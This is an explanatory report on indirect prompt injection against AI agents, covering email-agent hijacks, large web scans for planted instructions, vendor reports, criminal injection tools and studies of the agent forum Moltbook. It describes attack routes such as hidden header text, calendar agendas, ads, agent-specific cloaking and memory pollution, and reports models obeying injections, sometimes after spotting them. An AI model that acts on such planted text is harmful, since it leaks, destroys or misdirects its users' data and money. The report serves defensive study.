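# Untrusted inputs and deployed AI agents: exposure, measured risk, and the duties of operators and platforms

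## How an agent comes to act on text written by strangers

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools. The model takes in text and produces more text, and the tools turn some of its output into actions, such as sending email, running commands or buying things. People use agents to answer customers, fix software and keep calendars, and most of this work requires reading text that other people wrote. Anyone who can put text in front of an agent therefore has some chance of steering what it does.

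Several parties are involved. The model developer is the company that trains the language model. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and decides what it may access. The user gives the agent its tasks, and with a personal agent the user and the operator are often the same person. A platform is a site or service where agents read content or take actions, such as a forum, a shop or a code host.

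Untrusted input is any content an agent reads that neither its operator nor its user wrote or vouched for. Most of it is harmless. Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content an agent will read so that it acts against its user's wishes. A hijack occurs when the agent carries out such an instruction.

### One task, from request to action

A user might ask an agent to go through the morning's email, answer routine messages and flag the rest. The program that runs the model first assembles a text containing the operator's standing rules, a description of each tool (list messages, open one, send, archive) and the user's request. The model continues that text with a tool call, a short structured line that names a tool and fills in its settings. In this example, the first call lists the new messages. The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so the program carries out the call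 and adds the senders and subject lines to the text. Further calls add the body of each message. The model continues from this longer text, and may draft a reply to a supplier and call the sending tool, then archive a newsletter. The loop runs until the model writes a closing note to the user instead of another call.

Anyone who knows an email address can write to it, and the program appends those messages to the same text as the user's request. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that an attack may work without any direct input from the user.

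An agent that handles email has to read messages from strangers, and its job often requires it to act on them too. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) describes a case in which the operator's rules forbid sharing project details outside the company, and an outsider emails to ask when the next model will come out. If the user asked for a summary, the email is information to report. If the user asked the agent to answer new mail, the email is a request to handle, and the obvious response, answering the question, would break the operator's rule. A filter that examined only the email could not tell these cases apart, because the email is the same in both.

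The wording of a request matters partly because a broad request makes almost any email something the agent might have to act on. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, OpenAI advises users to give agents explicit instructions and to avoid broad ones that let the agent take whatever action it finds necessary in a mailbox.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

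Database programmers faced a version of this problem decades ago. In SQL injection, a program pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and a malicious visitor types something that the database then executes. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never executes the text.

In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) named prompt injection after SQL injection and hoped it could be fixed the same way, by keeping instructions and data in separate inputs. In April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models. Others had seen the problem before him. Willison (2025) credits a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with coining the term in May 2022, and the security company Preamble, in *5 Years of Defending AI and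 the Vulnerability Class*, dates its private report to OpenAI to 3 May of that year.

In those early examples, the attacker typed directly into the application. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described the indirect form, in which the attacker instead leaves instructions where the application will retrieve them. They showed that web page text invisible to human readers could affect Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user opened the page with the chat sidebar enabled.

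The fix for SQL injection does not carry over to language models. The program converts the operator's rule, the user's request and the stranger's email into the same kind of tokens, which are word fragments represented by numbers, and feeds them to the model in one sequence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a model has no inherent distinction between data and instruction, only a next token to predict. On this view, developers can make prompt injection less likely but may never rule it out as they can with SQL injection.

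Developers put tags around each stretch of text to show whether it came from the operator, the user or a tool, and they train models to rank these sources. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) summarises the published rules. OpenAI's specification gives tool output no authority by default, and Anthropic publishes a related but looser ranking for its model Claude. An agent should thus treat an email fetched by a tool as information and never as instructions to follow.

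But models learn this ranking in training, and they differ in what they learn. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between operator-level and user instructions. Some models favoured the operator's side, some favoured the user's, and in others the channel made no difference. The conflicts concerned formatting, wording and style, and involved no tool output or attacker, so the result is weak evidence about how often hijacks succeed. It does show that a model may not follow the ranking set out in its documentation.

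In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for the reason in the models' internal activity. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained simple classifiers to detect from that activity which tag a passage carried. When they ran the classifiers on text whose style did not match its tag, the results usually followed the style, so text that read like a user's request was classified as the user's even under a tool tag. The tag is therefore only one of several cues, and the attacker controls the others. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

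Some researchers have tried to build a firmer marker into the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the numerical representation of every data token, so that the same word enters the model in a different form depending on whether it arrives as instruction or as data. The researchers tested this on plain pretrained models that they fine-tuned on a public set of instruction examples, a setting quite different from a commercial agent with a mailbox. Even a perfect marker would not settle how far an agent should act on data. The user wanted the email about the release date answered, and the agent can't do that without acting on what the email asks.

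### Jailbreaks, deception and plain mistakes

In jailbreaking, the attacker is the user, who tries to get a model to break its developer's safety rules and gets what they wanted if the attempt works. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is usually the victim. The vocabulary is not settled. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, allow that jailbreaking can be a subclass or a goal of prompt injection. Willison (2024) holds that the two are different, and in *Adversarial Machine Learning* he objects to a taxonomy that classifies one under the other.

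The dispute over what prompt injection means affects who developers think is responsible for it. Willison thinks that developers who take it to mean coaxing a chatbot into saying something embarrassing tend to conclude that it is the model company's problem. It is also the operator's problem when an agent can forward a customer's file.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people into acting against their own or their employer's interest. In one example, which outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025, an email posed as an ordinary follow-up on a staffing matter to extract an employee's details. It worked 50% of the time when tested with one particular user request. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can grant refunds. The employer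 expects some customers to lie, so it caps the refunds.

The comparison is a sound argument for caps but a less sound account of what goes wrong, and The Decoder called a similar comparison by OpenAI misleading. A clerk fooled by a customer still knows that the customer, not the manager, was talking. Experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that a model can lose track of who is speaking. Deception can also work without an instruction. A forged invoice states a falsehood, and an agent that pays it has obeyed its user on bad information. The staffing email combined the two by placing a real instruction inside a false story, and in such cases injection and deception are hard to distinguish.

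Agents also do harm when no attacker is involved. Lecture slides from UT Austin list both attackers and accidents among the things that can control an untrusted source. An out-of-date file, for example, can mislead an agent. A model can also stop following rules as the text it is given grows longer. Kariyappa and Suh gave the model Gemma-4-31B an operator's rule to answer only in English, followed later by a request for French. With one unrelated exchange in between, the model kept the rule 61.7% of the time. With eight, it never did, although it could still detect the conflict almost perfectly when asked to look for it. An agent working through a long inbox might break its operator's rules in the same way. A harmful action that follows a strange email is therefore weak evidence of a hijack unless someone can trace the action to an instruction in the email.

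### Three conditions for data theft

The harm that security researchers report most often is data theft. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) reduces it to three conditions: the agent has access to private data, takes in untrusted content, and can communicate externally in a way that could send the data out. When all three hold, an attacker can plant an instruction to fetch private data and send it out.

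An inbox agent meets all three conditions by design, because the mailbox contains contracts and password resets, strangers write to it, and the agent can send mail. Removing the agent's ability to send mail may not be enough to stop leaks. Willison points out that an agent can also pass information to an attacker by requesting a web address, loading an image or giving the user a link to click.

Removing any one condition prevents the theft. Without private data, the attacker has nothing worth taking; without a way to send data out, the data stays where it is; and without untrusted content, the attacker's instruction never reaches the agent. Willison trusts this approach more than any filter, arguing that a product that catches 95% of attacks would fail by the ordinary standards of web security.

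Attackers may want more than theft, though. An inbox agent that can't send data out can still delete messages or leave the bank's fraud warning out of its summary. An agent with no private data can still post spam or pass the attacker's text on to other agents. Greshake and colleagues listed fraud, the spread of malware, manipulated summaries and loss of service alongside theft, and several of these need only one or two of Willison's three conditions. Cutting off untrusted content would stop them all, but it is the hardest condition to give up, since the inbox agent's job is to read strangers' mail.

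OpenAI covers these cases with two broader terms. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Sinks include sending data out, deleting files and paying invoices.

### Exposure, compliance and loss

Natanzi and Tang define risk as a combination of likelihood, exposure and impact. For an agent that reads strangers' text, the matching parts are exposure (how much untrusted input it reads, and what share of that is hostile), compliance (the chance that it carries out a hostile instruction it has read) and loss (the damage that follows).

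An agent's exposure to untrusted input, its likelihood of complying with an attack, and the resulting loss can vary separately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that agents on public channels are more exposed. Compliance depends on the model, the safeguards around it and the quality of the attack. Loss depends mostly on the agent's tools, and David C puts the maximum at the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to them. Two agents that fall for the same email equally often can therefore carry very different risks if one can only apply labels and the other can make payments.

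Exposure and compliance combine in a short formula. Let p be the share of items that are hostile and q the chance that the agent complies with a hostile one. Any single item then causes a hijack with probability pq and passes without one with probability 1 − pq. If the agent reads n items, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − pq)^n, and so

chance of at least one hijack = 1 − (1 − pq)^n.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one item in a thousand is hostile (p = 0.1%) and that the agent complies with one hostile item in a hundred (q = 1%). Each item then has a one in 100,000 chance (pq) of hijacking the agent. At 200 items a day, the agent reads 10,000 items in fifty days. About ten of them will be hostile, and the chance of at least one hijack is about 9.5%. At 100,000 items, it is about 63%. Researchers have measured p by scanning web pages and q by staging attacks, and have found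 that both vary widely.

When the risk is small, it is approximately n × p × q, so halving any one of the three roughly halves it. An operator can achieve the same reduction with a model that complies half as often or an agent that reads half as much. The expected loss is n × p × q multiplied by the average loss per hijack.

The formula holds only if p and q stay constant and the items are independent, and neither is a safe assumption. The 2% and 70% that Ye and colleagues found at the two ends of their scale came from the same kind of attack, worded differently. With p and n as above, a q of 2% gives an 18% chance of a hijack, and a q of 70% makes one nearly certain.

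Hijacking attempts are not independent, because attackers reuse text and operators use the same models. Suppose all ten hostile emails carry the same wording, which has a 1% chance of always working on this model and otherwise never works. The average number of hijacks is still 0.1, and the chance of at least one drops from 9.5% to about 1%. But if one email succeeds, all ten do, and so do the copies that reach other agents with the same model and safeguards. This may look like an improvement to a single operator, but it is much worse for a model developer with a million agents in use.

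The formula differs most from practice when attackers choose their targets. A share such as p describes hostile text that waits for whichever agent retrieves it. Greshake and colleagues already distinguished this passive route from an active one, in which the attacker sends the text directly to the victim, for instance by email. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are now developing tools for injection attacks on agents.

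Such an attacker can also try again. NIST, the US standards institute, advises that tests with repeated attempts may give more realistic results than tests with one. If someone sends twenty different emails to one agent, each with a one-in-ten chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The amount of honest mail in the inbox does not change this figure. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better, and has most reason to persist with the agents that control the most money or the most sensitive files. For those agents, exposure, compliance and loss rise together, so an estimate built from the average of each will be too low.

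## Hostile instructions on the public web: what two large scans found

Exposure is easiest to measure on the public web, because anyone can download a large copy of it and search for suspicious text. Two teams published such searches in April 2026, both using Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots hold two to three billion pages. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, counted the injections in part of one snapshot and tested a sample of them on language models. Google compared several snapshots to see whether attacks were becoming more common, but published no totals.

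### Eight pages in a million

Khodayari and colleagues processed about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (server names, such as a shop's main site or its separate help pages). Running a language model over every page would have cost too much, so they searched for fixed phrases. They gathered wordings, such as commands to disregard previous instructions, from earlier research, industry reports and published attacks, then swapped in synonyms to produce 3,963 phrases. The search found 27,860 matches.

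Many of the matches came from people writing about prompt injection, since a security tutorial contains the same words as an attack. Two reviewers therefore grouped the matches by text and placement, sorted them by hand, and kept only text that functioned as an instruction to a model, except that they accepted every match in HTTP headers, the technical lines a server sends ahead of a page, because such phrases have no ordinary use there. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, less than half of the original matches.

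The result is about eight affected pages per million, so an agent that opened 100,000 pages at random would encounter fewer than one on average. Agents do not choose pages at random, however, and their exposure depends on which sites they visit, because the injections are clustered, with an average of 34 affected pages on each affected host. An agent that works through an affected job board every morning may encounter them often.

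Khodayari and colleagues also report a larger total of 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. The additional 3,312 come from Censys and Shodan, two search engines that find servers by scanning internet addresses instead of following links. The researchers searched these services only for pages that matched their phrases, so they have no count of clean pages. The extra cases therefore help describe injections but can't show how common they are. A single template, an instruction for the model to repeat a fixed string forever, appears on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts. Since Common Crawl contributed only 285 hosts in all, most of those 1,018 must come from the two scanning services, and they may be the work of one owner or one piece of software.

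### Mostly site owners, and mostly nuisance

Site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl data and put more than half of those in headers. Another 17.6% were in material that outsiders supply to a platform, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings. Only 1.8% were in comments and other user posts, where a stranger can plant text on a trusted site. Those posts were on 127 pages, or about one page in nine million.

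The table gives the aims across all three sources. One text can have several aims, so the rows add up to more than 15,387.

| Aim | What the text asks the model to do | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Produce random numbers or repeated nonsense, or run a destructive command | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Content protection | Leave the page or personal details out of training and reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
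| Bot detection | Give itself away, for example by using a set phrase | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | Drop its current task, for no evident purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Reputation manipulation | Praise a product, cite the page as an authority or favour a job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Data theft | Reveal its hidden instructions, keys or other secrets | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and content protection as defensive, but a text can be both. In one, the writer asks for random numbers and then declares that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property, plainly to keep scrapers away. Disruption, content protection and bot detection all mainly target programs that collect web text in bulk. The researchers see the conflict between those programs and the owners of the text as the central setting for injections today. They take no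 side on whether owners may address agents in this way.

Data theft is very rare by comparison. Even if all ten pages with a data-theft injection had come from Common Crawl, they would be one page in 120 million. There were 157 attempts to run commands, such as those that delete files or database tables.

Google's researchers reached a similar view by a different method. They searched for well-known injection phrases, had Google's model Gemini judge the intent of each match and whether it fit the page's subject, and then had people review the results. Most of the initial matches were educational material. Most of the remaining injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, search promotion, attempts to turn agents away, or a small number of malicious attempts to steal data or destroy files. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*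 gives examples, including a prank instruction for visiting assistants to tweet like a bird and a malicious instruction to send internet addresses and credentials to an email address.

Some of these categories overlap. A site owner who asks assistants to add context to a summary is being helpful, but Google notes that the same technique could add misinformation. One attempt to turn agents away lures them to a page that never stops loading, which wastes the operator's time and money.

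Google found little skill in the malicious instructions. Its researchers saw few of the advanced data-theft techniques security researchers published in 2025, and thought the file-deletion commands were unlikely to work. Most of the authors seemed to be individuals running experiments or playing pranks. But the number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace that would triple it in a year. Without the underlying counts, nobody outside Google can tell whether the rise means dozens of new cases or thousands, or how much of it might be chance.

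### Out of sight and slow to disappear

A user who supervises an agent by watching its browser window would miss almost all of the injections, because few are visible on the page. About 70% of those in the combined data are in places that a browser never displays, such as headers, code comments and metadata. Khodayari and colleagues revisited the pages that had contained the other 4,608 in January 2026. Styling concealed 2,703 of these, for instance by shrinking the type to almost nothing or matching it to the background. Only 236 were visible, and most of the rest were no longer on the page.

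Concealment is weaker evidence of bad intent than it may seem, because a header is a reasonable place to leave a message for machines. Many programs strip a page down to its visible text before passing it to a model, so the model never receives an injection in a header. Headers hold just over half of the combined total, so an agent that receives only visible text is exposed to injections on fewer pages than the total count.

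Older copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive show that the injections also last. Among pages with a copy from three months earlier, 93% already contained an injection, as did 66% of those with a copy from a year earlier. The reviewers sorted all 15,387 injections into 363 templates, 54 of which cover 95% of cases. A filter that recognised those 54 would catch nearly every injection in this collection, though an attacker could get around it by rewording the text.

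### What models did with the text

To estimate how often models comply, Khodayari and colleagues selected 100 distinct injections at random and took one page containing each. They gave every page to 13 models in four formats: plain text, HTML code, the raw server response including headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser renders it. In each of the 5,200 runs, they asked the model to summarise the page and checked by hand whether it followed the injection instead.

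Models complied in 3.9% of plain-text runs, 1.1% of runs with HTML or a snapshot, and 0.2% of runs with the raw response. The smallest models, with up to eight billion parameters, complied most often on plain text, at 8%, while the other groups ranged from 2.4% to 3.4%. Across all formats, the two commercial models tested, including GPT-5.4, complied in five of 800 runs.

The researchers attribute the lower compliance with HTML to its structure, which shows when a passage is a comment or has invisible styling. Conversion to plain text removes those signs, so the hidden sentence looks like part of the article. However, HTML and raw responses often exceeded what a model could take in. About a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the raw ones failed for this reason, which lowered the measured compliance rates. Leaving out the failed runs raises the HTML figure only to about 1.4%, still well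 below plain text. The snapshots offer a cleaner comparison because only 3.5% of those runs failed, and compliance was just as low. But a snapshot of the rendered page may leave out some hidden text, in which case the model received fewer of the hidden instructions.

The commercial models pointed out the injection in a quarter of their runs, and the smallest models did so in about 5%. In six cases, a model identified the injection but still obeyed it, for example by switching to German.

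At eight affected pages per million and 3.9% compliance, an agent that reads 100,000 random web pages as plain text has roughly a 3% chance of following at least one injection. If it does, the most likely result is a spoiled summary. If a developer's model ran a million agents, each reading a thousand pages a day, they would together encounter about 8,000 affected pages and follow about 300 injections daily.

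Both inputs are uncertain. The sample weighted each text equally, whether it appeared once or thousands of times, so 3.9% is an average over wordings, and an agent encounters the common wordings far more often. The plain-text version would have omitted any header injections in the sample, which would lower the rate. The models only had to write a summary and had no tools, so the trials cannot show whether a model that follows a silly request would also send a payment.

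### What a crawl cannot see

Both teams used the same archive, Common Crawl, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent sources would be. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawlers, which excludes most social media. Google said in April that it would cover social media in a separate study, but it does not appear to have published one. The archive also omits customer-support systems, internal company pages and mailboxes, where agents tend to hold more valuable data than a tool that summarises blogs. The October 2025 snapshot predates Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where people have since found hostile posts.

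The search method is a second limit, because both teams began with known phrases and could find only attacks that use them. Khodayari and colleagues searched largely for override commands. This partly explains their finding that 99% of the injections try to override the model's task directly, from which they conclude that subtle persuasion is rare. A phrase search could miss an attack like the staffing email OpenAI described, which worked half the time by looking like routine business. The researchers call their count a lower bound and say it may miss injections in other languages, in disguised spelling and in images.

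A site can also show different text to different visitors, so an attacker who recognises an AI agent by its browser details could serve it an injection and serve everyone else, including Common Crawl, a harmless page. Nobody can estimate the number of such pages from an archive, which holds only what its crawler received. Some of the injections that had vanished by January 2026 might have been cases of this kind, so the researchers reloaded those pages in an ordinary browser and checked them by hand. That check would miss a page that shows its injection only to one particular agent.

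These gaps all lower the count, especially for capable attackers. A thief has reason to hide from crawlers and avoid well-known phrases, while a prankster does not. Crawls therefore give a fair picture of amateur injections but a poor one of professional attacks.

### Fraud attempts and tools for sale

Security companies instead look for attacks in the web traffic and suspicious pages that their products encounter. Their collections are better than a crawl for finding fraud but worse for estimating how common it is. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, briefly describes twelve cases and gives a longer account of a scam page that the team first reported in December 2025. The page sells "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments, and hidden text in its code tells an AI advertising reviewer to approve it. The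 team found a page with 24 separate attempts of this kind, in several languages and encodings, with the attacker's labels for the methods still in the code.

This took more effort than anything Google described, and it has an obvious commercial purpose. The other cases include a page that promotes a fake betting site to search assistants, hidden instructions to send $5,000 through PayPal, a page designed to make an agent buy running shoes, and a spa's attempt to get only good reviews. Across all of Unit 42's data, the most common aim was still irrelevant output, at 28.6%, followed by data destruction at 14.2% and getting past content moderation at 9.5%.

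Unit 42 grades severity by the writer's intent, so a one-line comment telling an AI to delete its database counts as critical even if no agent could carry it out. Google's researchers regarded similar commands as pranks. The two judgements are compatible, but a reader who sees only the severity grades will overestimate the danger.

A month later the security company Forcepoint published ten examples in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, one of which was the PayPal text that Unit 42 had already reported. The others include a donation scam, a command to delete what looks like a backup folder, and a request for an API key (a password that lets one program use another). The examples show only text on pages, so they do not support Sewani's claim that in every case an agent reads the page and a real-world action follows. Some may not be attacks. The request for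 an API key also includes an instruction for the model to keep quiet about "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest, so the page could well be a puzzle.

The companies also disagree about how organised the people writing these instructions are. Sewani sees the reuse of one template across several sites as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found far more reuse but concluded that their data show no coordination. Copying is enough to explain most of it, since people share jokes about AI scrapers as they do other jokes. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the Google and Forcepoint findings and notes that neither team saw a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

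None of this work identifies a victim. A count of injections shows what people wrote, but an injection does harm only if an agent reads it, obeys it and has the access to cause damage. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case of such text getting past an advertising checker in actual use. Successful attacks might go unnoticed, particularly where the only trace is a scam advertisement that should have been rejected.

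Later reports suggest that interest in stealing money this way is growing. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites in the summer of 2026 with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The clearest evidence of criminal investment comes from Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, the July 2026 research that Underhill drew on. The researchers watched closed criminal forums and found sellers offering subscriptions, from about $150 a month, to tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions for AI agents.

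Three of those four products deliver instructions by routes that no web crawl covers. The calendar tool puts its instructions in the meeting agenda. Some calendars add an invitation before the recipient has accepted it, so an assistant that summarises the day's meetings may read the text even if the user hasn't opened anything. Sellers also plan to place instructions in online advertisements. An advertisement loads separately from the page around it, so an attacker could reach agents on a site whose owner had done nothing wrong, and an archived copy of that site might not show the instructions.

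Not all of the products are good. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would process the instruction in one of the PDF files, because of where the tool had put it. Its researchers describe the techniques as experimental and had not seen criminals use them regularly or at large scale. They guess that criminals have had little incentive to change their methods because deceiving people still works well enough.

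## Moltbook: a social network where agents read one another's posts

Moltbook is an internet forum for AI agents. People may read it, but its rules allow only agents to post, comment and vote. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. It works much like Reddit, with thousands of topic communities, and most of its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal agents. By October, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) had analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents for *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*.

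Almost everything on Moltbook is untrusted input for the agents that read it, and many of those agents can also open their owners' files and accounts. Because the posts are public, researchers can count the hostile ones on a site that agents visit constantly. They can't get the same evidence by crawling the ordinary web, because nobody knows which pages agents open there.

### Reading on a schedule

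Schlicht has said that agents check the site about every half hour. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on the live site for a week. A timer started each session with a one-line instruction to check Moltbook and take part, and each agent completed about 400 sessions, or one every 25 minutes. The owner's settings affected where the agents posted. One with a talkative, helpful personality posted in nine communities, while two that differed from the default only in their language model kept to one. Because there was only one agent per setting, some of this variation may be due to chance.

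A user who asks an agent to read a page picks the page, waits for the answer and can usually check the source. When an agent reads Moltbook on a schedule, nobody picks the posts, and the agent keeps reading more of them without any further decision by its owner. An attacker can post and wait for the next round of visits without having to lure anyone to a page. Replies are public, so the attacker can see how agents responded and try another wording.

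A post can also stay in the agent's context after the visit ends. OpenClaw calls these timed runs heartbeats, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* that by default they share a session with the owner's conversation. A post that the agent read overnight may therefore still be in the model's context when the owner asks a question in the morning. The chat window does not show the background reading, and the owner sees nothing unless the agent finds something worth reporting. If the agent later saves a claim from the post to its memory file without the source, a stranger's assertion will look like the agent's own knowledge.

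### How much of the feed is hostile

For *When Agents Talk* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs collected 228,684 posts by more than 39,500 accounts, published between 28 January and 13 February. A language model classified 18.28% of the posts as harmful. Most of the harmful posts (12.88% of all posts) were manipulative, a category that covers flattery, appeals to fear and demands for obedience. Another 3.7% of all posts were toxic (insults and hatred), and 1.48%, or 3,378 posts, were explicitly malicious.

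The malicious share is the most reliable of these figures because a security specialist reviewed the posts that the model had flagged. For the other figures, reviewers checked a sample of about 400 posts from all categories. They disagreed with the model most often about manipulation, and 10a Labs warns that it may have over-counted those posts. Not all the malicious posts are injections. The two largest groups were a trading scam and predictions that civilisation would collapse. Others do target agents, by offering a skill (an installable package of instructions) from an unknown server, advertising free access to a model through a service that could record every request, or asking for API keys. These posts appeared among ordinary discussions of tools and trading, so an owner could not avoid them by keeping an agent out of a few bad communities.

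Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, searched 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from Moltbook's first nine days for patterns typical of attacks and found 15,915. They classed 61.5% of these as API injection, 31.9% as social engineering and only 3.7% as prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues, however, found that nearly all injections on the wider web openly tried to override the model's task. Both results depend heavily on the search terms. The categories in *Agents in the Wild* are also loose. Its example of prompt injection is a post with working code for cheating Moltbook's voting system, and its example of social engineering is a philosophical appeal to agents to break free of their safety rules. The paper concludes that social engineering "far outperforms" prompt injection, but its percentages don't measure how many attempts worked.

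They also report that attack posts scored six times as high as normal posts, averaging 309 points against 51. Much of this difference comes from four attack posts with between 586,000 and 731,000 points each. These four hold more than half of all the points that attack posts received, and without them the average would be at most about 136. The scores are also doubtful, because the top post had about 27 times as many points as there were agents in the dataset, and another post described a flaw that let an agent cast many votes at once. Attack posts also drew about twice as many comments as normal posts, a gap that the four posts could not have produced alone. Even a faked score, though, can put an attack post in front of agents that read the highest-ranked posts.

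*Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) gathered a third dataset of 370,737 posts from the first twelve days and found adversarial content in 12.8% of them. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) looked more broadly for language that might prompt another agent to act.

| Study | Posts | What it counted | Method | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 228,684 | Toxic, manipulative or malicious posts | Language model, with a sample checked by hand | 18.28% |
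| 10a Labs | 228,684 | Malicious posts only | Language model, then expert review | 1.48% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 370,737 | Adversarial content | Automatic classifier | 12.8% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 370,737 | References to injection | Keyword search | 1.5% |
| Zhang, Mei and colleagues | 137,485, plus comments | Seven types of attack | Pattern matching | About 3% |
| Manik and Wang | 39,026 | Wording that suggests an action | Word list | 18.4% |

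Some of the figures that look similar measure largely different things. The 18.4% comes from a list that includes words as common as "use" and "should", so it mostly measures how often agents give advice. The 1.5% comes from a keyword search that would match a warning about injection as readily as an attempt.

The samples also differ. Zerhoudi and colleagues put the site's total at about 717,500 posts by 8 February. Their dataset held roughly half that number, and the 10a Labs dataset held less than a third, even though it ran five days longer. About a third of the posts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' dataset had the same title and body as another post, so counting a repeated message once rather than every time it appears can change the result by several points. All of the hostile-content counts date from the site's first weeks, before Meta bought it, and may not describe the forum today.

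### A hundred posts

If 1.48% of all posts are malicious, an agent that reads 100 posts at random has about a 77% chance of seeing at least one malicious post (1 − 0.9852^100). An agent that visits every 25 minutes and reads two new posts each time would read 100 posts in less than a day.

The web scan by Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight pages per million. The two counts measure different things, because the malicious posts include scams that might fool a person as easily as an agent. But even if only one malicious post in ten were aimed at agents, those posts would still be well over a hundred times as common on Moltbook as pages with injections are on the web.

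Real feeds are not random, however. At 16:06 UTC on 31 January, one account published 4,999 posts in one minute. An agent that sorted the feed by newest just afterwards would have seen almost nothing else, while one that arrived the next day might have seen none of them. Bursts like this concentrate exposure on the agents that visit at the time, even though the average share stays the same.

The same operator apparently ran a second campaign that day, in which 1,884 posts imitated a hidden system message to win votes and followers. By most definitions this is prompt injection. Yet few of these posts can be among the 3,378 that 10a Labs classed as malicious, because the largest group of similar posts in that category made up only about 6% of it. Adding all 1,884 would raise the malicious share to 2.3% and the chance in the example to 90%, so one person with a script could change the estimate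 more than any refinement of the classifier. In February, Moltbook introduced a puzzle meant to be easy for a language model and hard for a person, but a spammer can have a model solve it.

When posts are ranked by popularity, agents that read the most popular ones see mostly the same posts, so a malicious post that gets to the top will reach many agents at once.

### What readers did

Counts of posts, like counts of web pages, show only exposure. 10a Labs says it did not try to measure whether any agent was compromised, and Manik and Wang could not tell whether an agent carried out an instruction it had read.

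Replies offer a little more evidence. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that 7.5% of responses to attack posts were warnings or reports, 4.9% were compliant, and 17% treated the post as an interesting philosophical question. Manik and Wang found that warnings were more common under posts with instructions than under other posts. But replies don't reliably show what agents did, because an agent can agree to something in a comment without doing it, or run a command without commenting.

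One episode on the live site comes closer to showing how agents respond to what they read. *Mind Viruses* (2026) traced a message that asked agents to post in a particular community, copy the request into their future posts and save it in memory. Seven accounts posting at regular intervals produced most of the traffic. Some other agents reposted the request, so a stranger's text evidently changed what they did. The researchers found no sign that those agents passed it on to others, and everyone else stopped when the seven accounts did. The request was also harmless, so an agent that agreed to write about its daily life might still refuse to hand over a password.

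Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built a replica of Moltbook to measure the effect of ordinary posts without exposing other people's agents. They used five OpenClaw agents with different personalities, all running on the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers planted posts that contained false information but no instructions to the agents. Some posts recommended a software version with a known security hole, some praised the riskier of two invented financial services, and some cited papers that do not exist. The researchers then asked each agent for advice on the same subject, as its owner might.

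The boldest agent gave the misleading advice 61% of the time when asked straight after reading a post with a moderator's name on it and unanimous support in the comments, while the sceptical agent did so 17% of the time. The agreement in the comments had more effect than the moderator's name. This favours attackers, who can open several accounts far more easily than they can become moderators. Access to web search did not reliably help, partly because the agents could choose not to use it.

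The false claim could affect a later session only if the agent had saved it to long-term memory. When the owner never asked the agent to save anything, it saved no false claims and its later answers did not change. When the owner asked it to review the session and save any useful findings, it saved the claim in 91% of runs and repeated the mistake in a new session in 76%.

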